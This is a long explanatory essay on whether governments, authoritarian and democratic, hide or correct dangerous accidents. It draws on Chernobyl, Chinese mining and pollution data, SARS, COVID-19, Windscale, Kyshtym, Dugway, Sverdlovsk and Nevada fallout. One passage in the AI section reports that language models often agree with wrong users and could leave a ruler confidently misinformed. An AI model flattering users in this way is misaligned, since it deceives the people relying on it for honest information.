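The delay most clearly harmed children. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, counts two workers who died in the immediate aftermath and 134 plant staff and emergency workers with radiation sickness, of whom 28 died (*Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident*, 2011). Most of them received their doses at the burning plant before any public warning could have helped. For children elsewhere, the main danger was radioactive iodine, which fell on pasture and reached them through cows' milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and young children received the highest doses.

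This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about 6 per cent is left after 32 days. Families could have avoided most of the danger by giving up fresh milk for a month or two, but only if they were told to at once. UNSCEAR attributes the high thyroid doses to contaminated milk and the "lack of prompt countermeasures". Evacuation could not solve this problem, because more than six million people stayed in contaminated areas.

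Thyroid cancer among people who had been children at the time began to rise sharply around 1990. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2018) counts almost 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 in 1986, in Ukraine, Belarus and the four worst-hit regions of Russia. Not all of these were due to Chernobyl, because the cohort was also getting older and doctors were looking harder with better equipment. The committee estimates that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among people who were not evacuated, with a range from 7 to at least 50 per cent. Applying that share to all the cases gives roughly 5,000 cancers, but the true number could be under 1,500 or over 10,000. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, and 15 of the patients had died by 2005.

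An honest warning could probably have prevented most of these cancers if everybody had followed it, since the children's doses came almost entirely from fresh milk in the first few weeks. But many village families drank milk from their own cow and would have needed a replacement, and some children had breathed in iodine before anyone could have warned them. Even so, a warning about milk on 26 or 27 April would have cost very little and could have spared thousands of people an operation.

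Estimates of the total death toll differ much more widely. A UN study in 2005 projected about 4,000 deaths among the clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace put the toll at 200,000 between 1990 and 2004. Low doses spread over millions of people may cause cancers that no one can distinguish from ordinary ones. Secrecy accounts for only part of either total, because the radioactive cloud would have spread under any government.

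### Two official explanations

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation went to Vienna to explain the accident to foreign experts. It blamed an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found this account plausible and based its first report on it. In that report, the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the group criticised the reactor's tendency to gain power as its water boiled and warned that some details might be wrong. But the delegation had not told the experts about the flaw in the control rods.

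Soviet leaders knew that the operators' actions were only part of the cause. On 3 July, seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Shcherbina told the Politburo that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous" by design and that the country should stop building them. The Chernobyl plant's later account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, says that political leaders approved the decision to blame the staff.

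The advisory group revised its report in 1992, and several of the original charges did not survive.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system, against procedure | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
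| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, and far more dangerous than the 1986 report had recognised |

The revision put more of the blame on the reactor's design, because a well-designed reactor would have survived the operators' serious mistakes. The group still thought that some of the operators' actions were badly misjudged, above all their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was clearly not in its intended state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, disputed parts of the new version too.

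Western analysts, who could not reconcile the Soviet figures, first suggested the rod effect publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another Vienna conference in 1987. The Soviet commission published the full history, including Ignalina, in its 1991 report.

### Can one accident tell us about a type of government?

The Soviet Union had the power to act. It evacuated Pripyat in an afternoon and put some 440,000 people to work on the clean-up in 1986 and 1987. It also repaired its other RBMK reactors. Within six weeks of the accident, engineers had announced the main changes, such as extra neutron absorbers and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the control rods. Later they redesigned the rods and added a separate shutdown system that works in 2.5 seconds.

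Almost all of these repairs had been proposed before 1986. The government could have ordered them at any time, but it lacked the motive until the reactor exploded. While making them, it told the world that the operators were to blame. This is a problem for a simple version of the democratic claim, since the state corrected the technical error without admitting it in public. It is also a problem for the argument that authoritarian states benefit from being decisive, because the government did not use its ability to act quickly in the ten years when doing so would have prevented the accident.

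Other features of the Soviet Union may matter as much as the absence of elections. Its nuclear industry grew out of the weapons programme and kept the habits of military secrecy. Democracies had weapons programmes too, and in 1957 both Britain's Windscale fire and the Soviet explosion at Kyshtym began in plants that made plutonium for bombs. Central planning also pressed plants to put electricity production ahead of almost everything else. Not every communist government behaved alike, either. Poland began giving its children iodine on 29 April to keep their thyroids from absorbing radioactive iodine.

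The best evidence that openness made a difference comes from changes within the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader in 1985, was starting to allow more public criticism under his policy of glasnost. In October 1986 a group of sick clean-up workers wrote to Pravda that they had no proper medical care or winter clothes. The editor passed the letter to the Politburo, and Gorbachev signed a resolution condemning their treatment as "unacceptably heartless". Reporting had improved, but there was still little electoral accountability because voters could not remove him. The improvement was also limited, and in 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov was still complaining to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing an engineer's account of the accident.

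Yaroshinskaya obtained the Politburo's secret Chernobyl minutes only as a member of parliament, in December 1991, the last month of the Soviet Union. Officials refused to let her use parliament's copying machine, so she copied the minutes at the offices of the newspaper Izvestia. By then, children who had drunk contaminated milk were already falling ill.

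## Can authoritarian governments get honest reports of danger?

On the morning of the Chernobyl explosion, officials in Moscow needed to know that the reactor was wrecked, but the plant's director told them it was intact. Even a ruler who doesn't care about the victims of an accident usually wants to hear about it, because he may lose money or his position as a result. Authoritarian governments have therefore looked for ways to get honest reports without letting people criticise them freely. Some work quite well, but mostly for dangers that the government already knows to look for.

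### Why officials hide bad news

Suppose an authoritarian government learns that a solvent is giving factory workers fatal liver disease. It tells each provincial governor to keep deaths from liver disease below 100 a year and promises to promote those who succeed. A governor can do this by making the factories safer, but that costs money and annoys their owners. The governor's own health department counts the deaths, so it can instead record some of them as alcohol poisoning. Doctors know the real cause, but no newspaper will print what they say and no rival candidate will bring it up. The government then promotes the governor for reporting 97 deaths, even though the factories are as dangerous as before.

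Harsher penalties for missing the target don't solve this problem, because they also give the governor more to lose by telling the truth. Officials in democracies also have targets and manipulate the figures, but outsiders can contradict them in public without going to prison.

Rulers also struggle to find out what their people think. Repression frightens people into hiding their discontent, so the ruler no longer knows how much there is, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ruler can ease the dilemma by holding elections that allow some competition, since the results reveal some of the discontent. Surprisingly, this may allow him to use more repression.

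The problem can also get worse over time. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who has jailed or killed his opponents has more to fear from losing power, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones. He then has fewer people around him who would recognise a disaster in time or dare to mention it.

### Deaths just under the ceiling

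In 2004, China's central government began setting each province a separate yearly ceiling on deaths from each of several kinds of accident. Officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Nobody can control fatal accidents precisely, so if deaths were counted honestly, about as many provinces should finish just above a ceiling as just below it. Instead, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it, in every category of accident.

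This is strong evidence that officials manipulated the figures, but it doesn't show how many people died. Officials in a province with 103 deaths and a ceiling of 100 have to hide only three. If the province had 150 deaths, they might hide 50, or they might give up and report them all. Officials could also have moved some deaths into another category or into the next year, so some of the missing deaths may still be in the records. And a governor close to the ceiling in November might have prevented some deaths by shutting dangerous mines until January.

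The ceilings may also have saved lives. Fisman and Wang found that deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. Those officials had a new reason to hide deaths, so part of the difference may be due to underreporting. But reported coal mine deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, while the government closed thousands of small mines. Local officials are unlikely to have been hiding more than 6,000 miners' deaths a year by 2018, so most of that fall was probably real.

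Small accidents are the easiest to conceal. In October 2026 a court in Shanxi, a northern coal province, jailed 41 people over 48 fatal mining accidents between 2006 and 2022, according to *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The accidents killed 54 people, so at least 42 of them killed one person each. The crimes included bribing officials and failing to report accidents, which delayed some rescues. A week later, China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reported that local officials had falsified records in another case.

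Officials can't hide a disaster like the gas explosion that killed 82 people at a Shanxi coal mine in May 2026. Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026) reported about two weeks later that three county officials responsible for emergency management were being investigated. The prospect of such an investigation gives officials a good reason to inspect mines properly, but also a reason to keep quiet about a single death that nobody outside the village has noticed.

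### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

Hiding an infectious disease is particularly harmful because the disease keeps spreading. SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Officials treated early reports as secret, and hospitals elsewhere had little warning. On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 in one military hospital. He wrote to two television stations. Neither broadcast his letter, but it reached the American magazine Time.

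On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. The earlier count was too low partly because military hospitals did not answer to the city's health officials. But Jiang had found the truth by asking colleagues, and the health ministry could have done the same. After the dismissals, China brought the epidemic under control within about three months.

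The government also tried to repair the reporting by building an online system that let hospitals tell national authorities about dangerous infections without waiting for each layer of local government to pass the news up. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local authorities did not use the system as intended. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat on 30 December about patients with a disease like SARS. On 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. Until important local political meetings were over, the city kept announcing that there were no new cases. Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and many people in China were furious.

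Responsibility for the delay in warning the public extended beyond Wuhan's government. The city's mayor said on television that he had needed permission from above to release information. The Associated Press later reported that national health officials had privately warned provincial colleagues of a serious epidemic on 14 January, six days before the government told the public that the virus was spreading between people. Better reporting to Beijing would not have been enough to warn Wuhan's residents.

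### Using reporters to watch local officials

A free press would have helped Beijing learn about the outbreak in Wuhan, but it would also have let people in other cities find out how many others were angry. Rulers have tried to get the information without letting citizens learn of each other's anger. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that they run opinion polls that only officials may read and set up offices to receive petitions. Some also allow limited journalism.

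*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, argues that a dictator who lives off taxes on a productive economy needs competent officials, and reporters help him find out which ones are lazy or corrupt. A dictator with plenty of oil can get by with bad officials, so he has less use for reporters. The three economists followed many countries over time and found that the media were less free where there was more oil, especially in undemocratic countries. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that rulers use the media for information, because oil money can also pay for more censors.

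Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, works out how a ruler might allow just enough journalism. In the model, reporters write about districts where people are suffering, and the government punishes the officials in charge of them. Let g be what an official gains from corruption, q the chance that reporters expose a corrupt official's district, and b the fraction by which honest government reduces that chance. Honest officials sometimes have bad luck and face punishment too, so the penalty p deters corruption only if

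p × q − p × (1 − b) × q ≥ g, that is, p ≥ g / (b × q).

If reporters expose the districts of one in five corrupt officials, and honesty halves the chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain from dishonesty to keep officials honest. If censors cut the chance of exposure to one in twenty, the penalty must be at least forty times the gain. Censorship therefore weakens the threat that keeps officials honest.

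The ruler accepts some of that drawback because unhappy districts might rebel if they knew how many others were unhappy. So the government lets reporters publish bad news up to a limit and then stops them. Suppose there are 1,000 districts and the limit is 100 stories. In a good year, 80 districts are in trouble and the papers report on all of them. In a terrible year, 400 are in trouble but the papers report on only 100. Readers who see 100 stories cannot tell whether 100 districts are in trouble or many more.

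In Lorentzen's model, the government learns about the districts from the same reports as the public, so when it stops them it no longer knows how much discontent there is or which other officials to punish. It has full information in good years but loses most of it in the worst ones. Controlling reports this way may be sensible for staying in power, but it is a bad way to detect disasters. It also works only if reporters stick to local failures, so it offers little protection against the central government's own mistakes, such as the grain quotas of the Great Leap Forward.

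Chinese censorship has often resembled the model. In 1994, state television began a prime-time investigative programme whose subjects included local corruption. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. They found that censors often left criticism of the government up but tended to remove posts that might bring people together to act. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret orders to the media and found that, over time, propaganda authorities banned fewer reports and more often told editors how to handle them.

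The government can take back this limited freedom. Lorentzen's model predicts that a ruler may tighten control of the press when the internet lets more news escape, because the ruler can then tolerate less bad news in the papers. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) reports that by 2020 the authorities had begun to suppress even economic reporting, where journalists once had more leeway, and had arrested some who published bad news.

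### The Wenzhou train collision

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train hit another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment, which failed to show that a train was on the track ahead. High-speed trains were the showpiece of the railway ministry, a powerful national body, so the crash was not the kind of local scandal that Beijing usually encouraged reporters to investigate.

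Passengers and local residents described the crash on Weibo, a microblogging site, before the ministry had explained anything. The next day, people saw workers burying part of a train and suspected that they were burying evidence. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage after officials had given up looking for survivors. The New York Times reported that people posted 26 million messages about the crash on China's two main microblogs within days. Newspapers also covered the crash, despite instructions not to, until the propaganda authorities ordered them to stop about a week after it happened.

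In August the government ordered safety checks across the network, suspended approval of new railway projects and cut the top speed on the fastest lines from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour. It also lowered the limits on some slower lines. An official inquiry in December blamed faulty signal design and bad management, and held 54 people responsible.

Online anger was probably not the only cause of these changes. The government had dismissed the railway minister for corruption in February, and his successor had announced a limit of 300 kilometres an hour in April. Forty deaths would also have worried any government that hoped to sell its trains abroad. But the public had made it much harder for the ministry to blame the lightning and drop the matter. Citizens who could not vote out an authoritarian government still forced it to explain itself, but only while the censors were slow to act.

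### Replacing officials with machines

If officials falsify figures, a ruler can try to bypass them and measure things directly. China did this with air pollution in the 2010s. Local officials had been responsible for both cleaning the air and reporting how dirty it was. The government installed monitors that automatically sent readings to the national authorities.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings before and after cities switched to automatic monitoring, which happened on different days in different cities. Recorded levels of PM10, small particles that people can inhale, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. A new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so the sudden jump suggests that the old figures were too low.

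More than 70 per cent of the cities showed increases, and the average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Only 33 cities had increases that were statistically significant individually, so the results do not establish underreporting in each of the others. Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where people had the most to gain from accurate figures. After the change, Chinese internet users searched more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that some had not realised how much protection they needed.

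This is probably the best evidence that an authoritarian state can repair its information without a free press. But officials soon found other ways to cheat. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into monitoring equipment so it would record cleaner air. In September 2026, China's environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A new environmental code, in force since August, specifically forbids swapping samples and fabricating records. The fraud may well be smaller than before, because tampering with a machine takes more people and leaves physical evidence, which makes it riskier than writing down a false number.

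A monitor also measures only what it is designed to measure. Beijing already knew that PM10 was harmful and where most people breathed it. A PM10 monitor outside the solvent factory would have shown clean air, because it could not detect the solvent that was making the workers' livers fail.

### Will AI tell rulers the truth?

AI might get around this limit, because it can search large amounts of text, images and records for patterns that nobody specified in advance. It also has no career to protect, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, counts among its attractions for dictators. A ruler who relies on people to watch others has to worry about the watchers' loyalty, and with AI he needs fewer watchers.

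China's environment ministry already uses AI in this way. In November 2026, its head of enforcement described how AI models and satellites help to find water pollution and fraud in vehicle emissions tests (*Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement*, 2026). He runs the programme, so he is not a neutral witness, but catching emissions fraud is a plausible use of the technology because the ministry knows what fraud looks like and can send an inspector to check.

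The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace expect AI to do authoritarian rulers more harm than good. In the essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), they argue that a ruler's beliefs influence which data the state collects and what its algorithms look for, so the results tend to confirm what he already thought. If police train a system on past arrests, for instance, it will direct them back to the groups they have always suspected. Democracies build biased systems too, but the people they harm can complain, sue or protest. Farrell and colleagues also point to China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping presented as a success for big data. Some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the figures, and some of those villagers became poor again.

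Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has tested part of this argument on censorship. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which he presented in 2025, he describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which people who fear punishment say less, or say it in code, so an AI system has fewer honest examples to learn from. His experiments with Chinese data, as summarized in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper (Marginal Revolution, *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023), found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, and that its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when a ruler most needs to know what is going on.

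More recent accounts mostly agree that people are still needed. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a system in which AI does the first scan and human censors decide the difficult cases, because users keep inventing new puns and slang. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, admits to finding some hope in this. Language models have also improved enormously since Yang's early experiments and may be much better at understanding puns, but they still can't detect complaints that people are too afraid to write.

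In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also argue that AI would flag too many innocent people to be useful for predicting who will rebel. If a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would create new enemies, while ignoring the warnings would make the system useless. This is a good argument, but it matters less for technological dangers, because a false alarm about a factory wastes only an inspector's afternoon.

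Their point about local officials carries over better. Officials who want to look competent can leave incidents out of the data, and AI then turns the incomplete data into a precise-looking forecast. Officials can also misuse the system. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned angry bank customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A red code was supposed to mean an infection risk.

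AI may help authoritarian rulers most by suppressing dissent, but this makes it harder for them to learn about dangers. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that AI surveillance in China reduces dissent, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. Public anger was one reason the railway ministry had to answer for the Wenzhou crash, and a government that can prevent such anger will learn less from it.

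Rulers may also ask a chatbot for advice. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to the court of China's Qin dynasty, where the powerful eunuch Zhao Gao tested officials' loyalty by making them agree to an obvious falsehood. Language models often agree with users who are wrong, so they could leave a ruler confident and badly informed, though the comparison isn't evidence that this has happened. Elected leaders use the same chatbots, but a minister who believes a flattering answer still has to face reporters and the opposition.

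The optimists' best case is probably something like an AI system that reads every hospital record in the country and detects an unusually high rate of liver disease among workers who handle solvents. It could warn the central government before any governor thought to hide the deaths. The system would keep working only if doctors continued to record the disease honestly after the governor learned where the warning had come from.

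## Do democracies also hide dangerous accidents?

Every democracy keeps some technology secret from its own voters, usually because it has military uses. Reporters cannot visit the sites, outside scientists cannot check the data, and voters don't know there is anything to ask about. If elections and a free press make governments correct their mistakes, they should do so least well when the technology is secret. Britain and the United States hid serious dangers in their nuclear and biological weapons programs from their citizens, sometimes for decades, though they had more trouble than the Soviet Union in hiding them completely.

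### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's atomic bombs in two graphite reactors. The graphite stored energy as neutrons knocked its atoms out of place, so operators heated it from time to time to release the energy gradually. On 8 October 1957 they heated it a second time, too soon and too quickly. Some of the fuel probably burst out of its metal casing and caught fire, though the exact cause is still uncertain. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day.

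Before the deputy manager, Tom Tuohy, left home to fight the fire, he told his wife and children to stay indoors and keep the windows closed, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The neighbours did not get this advice. The local MP later asked why the public had heard nothing for almost 24 hours. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, answered that the measured radioactivity had never come near a dangerous level (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 12 November 1957). That was a weak excuse, because on the night of the fire the staff thought the whole reactor might ignite.

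The plant handled contaminated milk much better. On 12 October its health physicists found up to 0.8 microcuries of radioactive iodine per litre in local samples. Britain had no official limit, so they agreed on 0.1, and the manager stopped the sale of local milk the same day. Police officers and the Milk Marketing Board woke farmers to tell them. *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten 2011) reports that by 15 October the ban covered 200 square miles and about 600 farms. It lasted until late November in the worst places, and farmers received compensation for some three million litres of discarded milk. Soviet families near Chernobyl needed this kind of warning and did not get it.

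The early estimate put the Windscale release at 20,000 curies of radioactivity. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reported a new estimate of twice as much radioactive debris, which might mean several dozen more cancers. Estimates of the eventual deaths run to about 100, too few to distinguish from deaths from ordinary cancers.

Macmillan was less open about what had gone wrong. Sir William Penney, a leader of the British bomb project, questioned 37 people and delivered his report on 26 October. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted the government to publish it in full. On 8 November Macmillan promised Parliament "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he gave it a less technical version of the report. The original, *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, became public only in January 1988.

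He had at least two reasons. Britain was trying to restart nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the report's criticisms could have put the Americans off, according to a journal editor quoted in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017). Officials had also warned that the report would damage public confidence in nuclear power (*Windscale accident papers released*, Learning on Screen, 1988).

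The public version blamed the accident on poor instruments and misjudgements by unnamed staff. Reporters tried to identify the staff, and named at least one man who had been away throughout the crisis. Penney's own report praised the staff's response to the fire and was very critical of their organisation. The only written guidance for the heating had been a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Like the Soviet government after Chernobyl, the British government found it convenient to blame the operators.

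When the papers came out, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that they revealed nothing new about the fire's causes or effects, because the government had produced four White Papers within a year (Hansard (1988)). He had a point, since Macmillan had admitted in 1957 that the Authority's organisation was deficient, and Britain soon set up a nuclear inspectorate. So the government corrected many of its mistakes while hiding part of the evidence. The secrecy mostly prevented people from judging fairly who had made the mistakes.

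Windscale's record before the fire may be worse. Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that newly released papers revealed an earlier accident in 1957. He said it contaminated more than 800 farms and that the public went on drinking their milk (Hansard, 1989). If he was right, the authorities banned milk after the fire partly because they could not hide a burning reactor.

### The explosion near Kyshtym

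On 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed without anyone noticing. The waste heated to 350 degrees and blew off a 160-ton concrete cover. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Mayak was secret.

Published figures for the Kyshtym release differ by a factor of ten. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War*, Thomas Rabl's 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal, gives 20 million curies. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent of 2 million. The larger figure includes material that fell back close to the tank, while the smaller one covers what the wind carried away. Even the smaller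 figure is a hundred times the early estimate for Windscale. However, the two accidents released different substances, and curies alone don't show how much harm each did.

The authorities emptied the most contaminated villages within ten days, but people there still received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. About 1,000 milligrays in a short time can cause radiation sickness. People in some other villages stayed for up to 250 days. The state moved more than 10,000 people. It made peasants slaughter their animals and bury their crops without ever telling them why. The regional press suggested that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights.

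The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989. The official news agency said it had kept quiet for so long because the accident happened at a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

The United States helped to keep the secret. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and said nothing, to protect the image of the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Rabl may overstate how much the agency understood. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, an internal CIA memo from 1978, called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", although that was what had happened. But the memo supports Rabl's account of the motive. It advised against releasing even an unclassified account, because doing so could draw the agency into the American debate about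 reactor safety and nuclear waste. Hanford also stored waste in tanks, so people living nearby had good reason to want to know that such a tank could explode.

Americans still found out about the Kyshtym disaster long before the Soviet government admitted it. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in Britain, described it in New Scientist in 1976. A year later, an American campaign group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain CIA papers that mentioned it, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, publicly dismissed Medvedev's story, but scientists at Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, were free to contradict them and supported it. Soviet files later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth than the Los Alamos scientists, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet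 nuclear disasters* (2019).

### Dead sheep in Utah

In March 1968 an American jet spraying the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, released some of it too high. Over the next few days about 6,000 sheep died on nearby ranches. At first the army would not say that it had been testing nerve agents. About a week after the test, Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document describing it.

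The army paid the ranchers without accepting blame. In early 1969 a television programme about chemical and biological weapons prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, to begin questioning the Pentagon in public. Congress held hearings and then restricted open-air testing. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and end an offensive programme dating from 1943.

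Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, including nerve agents, and promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. If outrage over the sheep had decided the matter, he should have given up nerve agents before anything else, so this is hard to count as a victory for public scrutiny.

Nixon's strategic reasons better explain his decision to give up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the side that uses them, so generals had little use for them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had no interest in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. These arguments had been available for years, but nobody in the White House had acted on them. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in the spring of 1969, when Congress was already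 asking awkward questions. That scrutiny probably explains the timing of the review, but Nixon gave up the weapons because they had little military value.

Even in this relatively successful case of exposure, an army report admitting that nerve agent had killed the sheep became public only in 1998.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, in 1972, then expanded its secret programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials could tell themselves that the Americans must be cheating too. They had no free press at home to challenge this belief, and little reason to trust a promise about secret laboratories in another country.

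Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The authorities blamed infected meat sold outside the state shops. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980. It had kept quiet about Kyshtym, which reflected badly on nuclear plants everywhere, but an illegal weapons programme would embarrass only the Soviet Union.

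The meat story was believable because anthrax infects livestock and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued against biological weapons during the Nixon administration, found the Soviet account plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in America in 1988. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993.

Meselson and colleagues (1994) published the results in Science as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*. The KGB had taken away most of the hospital records, so the researchers started with a list of the dead, visited graves, and asked survivors and relatives where each victim had lived and worked. They then mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Further south, along the same line,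 sheep and cattle had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away.

The victims had been in a straight strip, whereas contaminated meat would have sickened families who bought from the same shops. Weather records pointed to Monday 2 April, when the wind blew from the north along the strip. Some victims were reservists who had been there only for daytime classes that week. Investigators concluded that the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air that day.

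Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, provided independent evidence from autopsy notes and tissue samples they had hidden from the authorities. The damage was worst around the lungs and in the lymph nodes of the chest, as expected in people who had breathed in the spores.

By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible. The doctors' courage mattered, but they could not safely publish what their samples showed, so the samples had gone unused for more than a decade.

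### Fallout from Nevada

The United States tested nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada from 1951 to 1962, mostly when the wind blew away from Los Angeles and Las Vegas and towards small towns in Nevada and Utah. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, told people in those towns that they were in no danger.

In a 1997 study, the National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests had released about 150 million curies of radioactive iodine. This was roughly three times as much as Chernobyl released, though spread over many explosions and a much larger area. The iodine reached children through milk, as it did in Ukraine. The institute estimated that this exposure would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. After Kodak complained in 1951 that fallout was spoiling its film, the commission agreed to tell film makers about coming tests, but it gave parents no comparable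 warning about milk.

In 1953 thousands of sheep died in and around southern Utah, and ranchers sued the government. They lost in 1956, after government witnesses blamed malnutrition and poor range conditions. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them reviewed documents that had since come to light and found that the government had deceived his court. A higher court overturned his 1982 ruling.

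The denial began to break down in the late 1970s. People in the affected towns had been counting the cancers among their neighbours, and Congress and reporters obtained old government files. In 1979 Joseph Lyon and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that leukaemia deaths had been more than twice as common among southern Utah children exposed to the fallout as among those who grew up there before or after. The number of deaths was small, so the study alone proved little, but the files showed that government scientists had privately worried about the same danger.

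Nearly 1,200 people sued the US government over cancers they blamed on its nuclear tests. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in ten of the 24 cases he tried first. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 1987, holding that the government could not be sued over this kind of policy decision. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. It let the scheme lapse in 2024, then revived it in 2025 with payments of $100,000 and wider eligibility. In Britain, men who took part in the country's own bomb tests claim that officials withheld medical information. Brunskill's *New evidence comes to light for Britain’s nuclear test veterans* reports that police are considering the claim.

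### How the secrets came out

The delays before a full official admission do not flatter democracies.

| Case | First public challenge or warning | Full official admission | Delay until admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | Milk ban, within days | Penney report, 1988 | 30 years |
| Nevada fallout, from 1951 | Ranchers' lawsuit, mid-1950s | Apology by Congress, 1990 | 39 years |
| Dugway, 1968 | Senator's document, about a week later | Army report, 1998 | 30 years |
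| Kyshtym, 1957 | Medvedev's article abroad, 1976 | Soviet news agency, 1989 | 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Foreign reports, within a year | Yeltsin, 1992 | 13 years |

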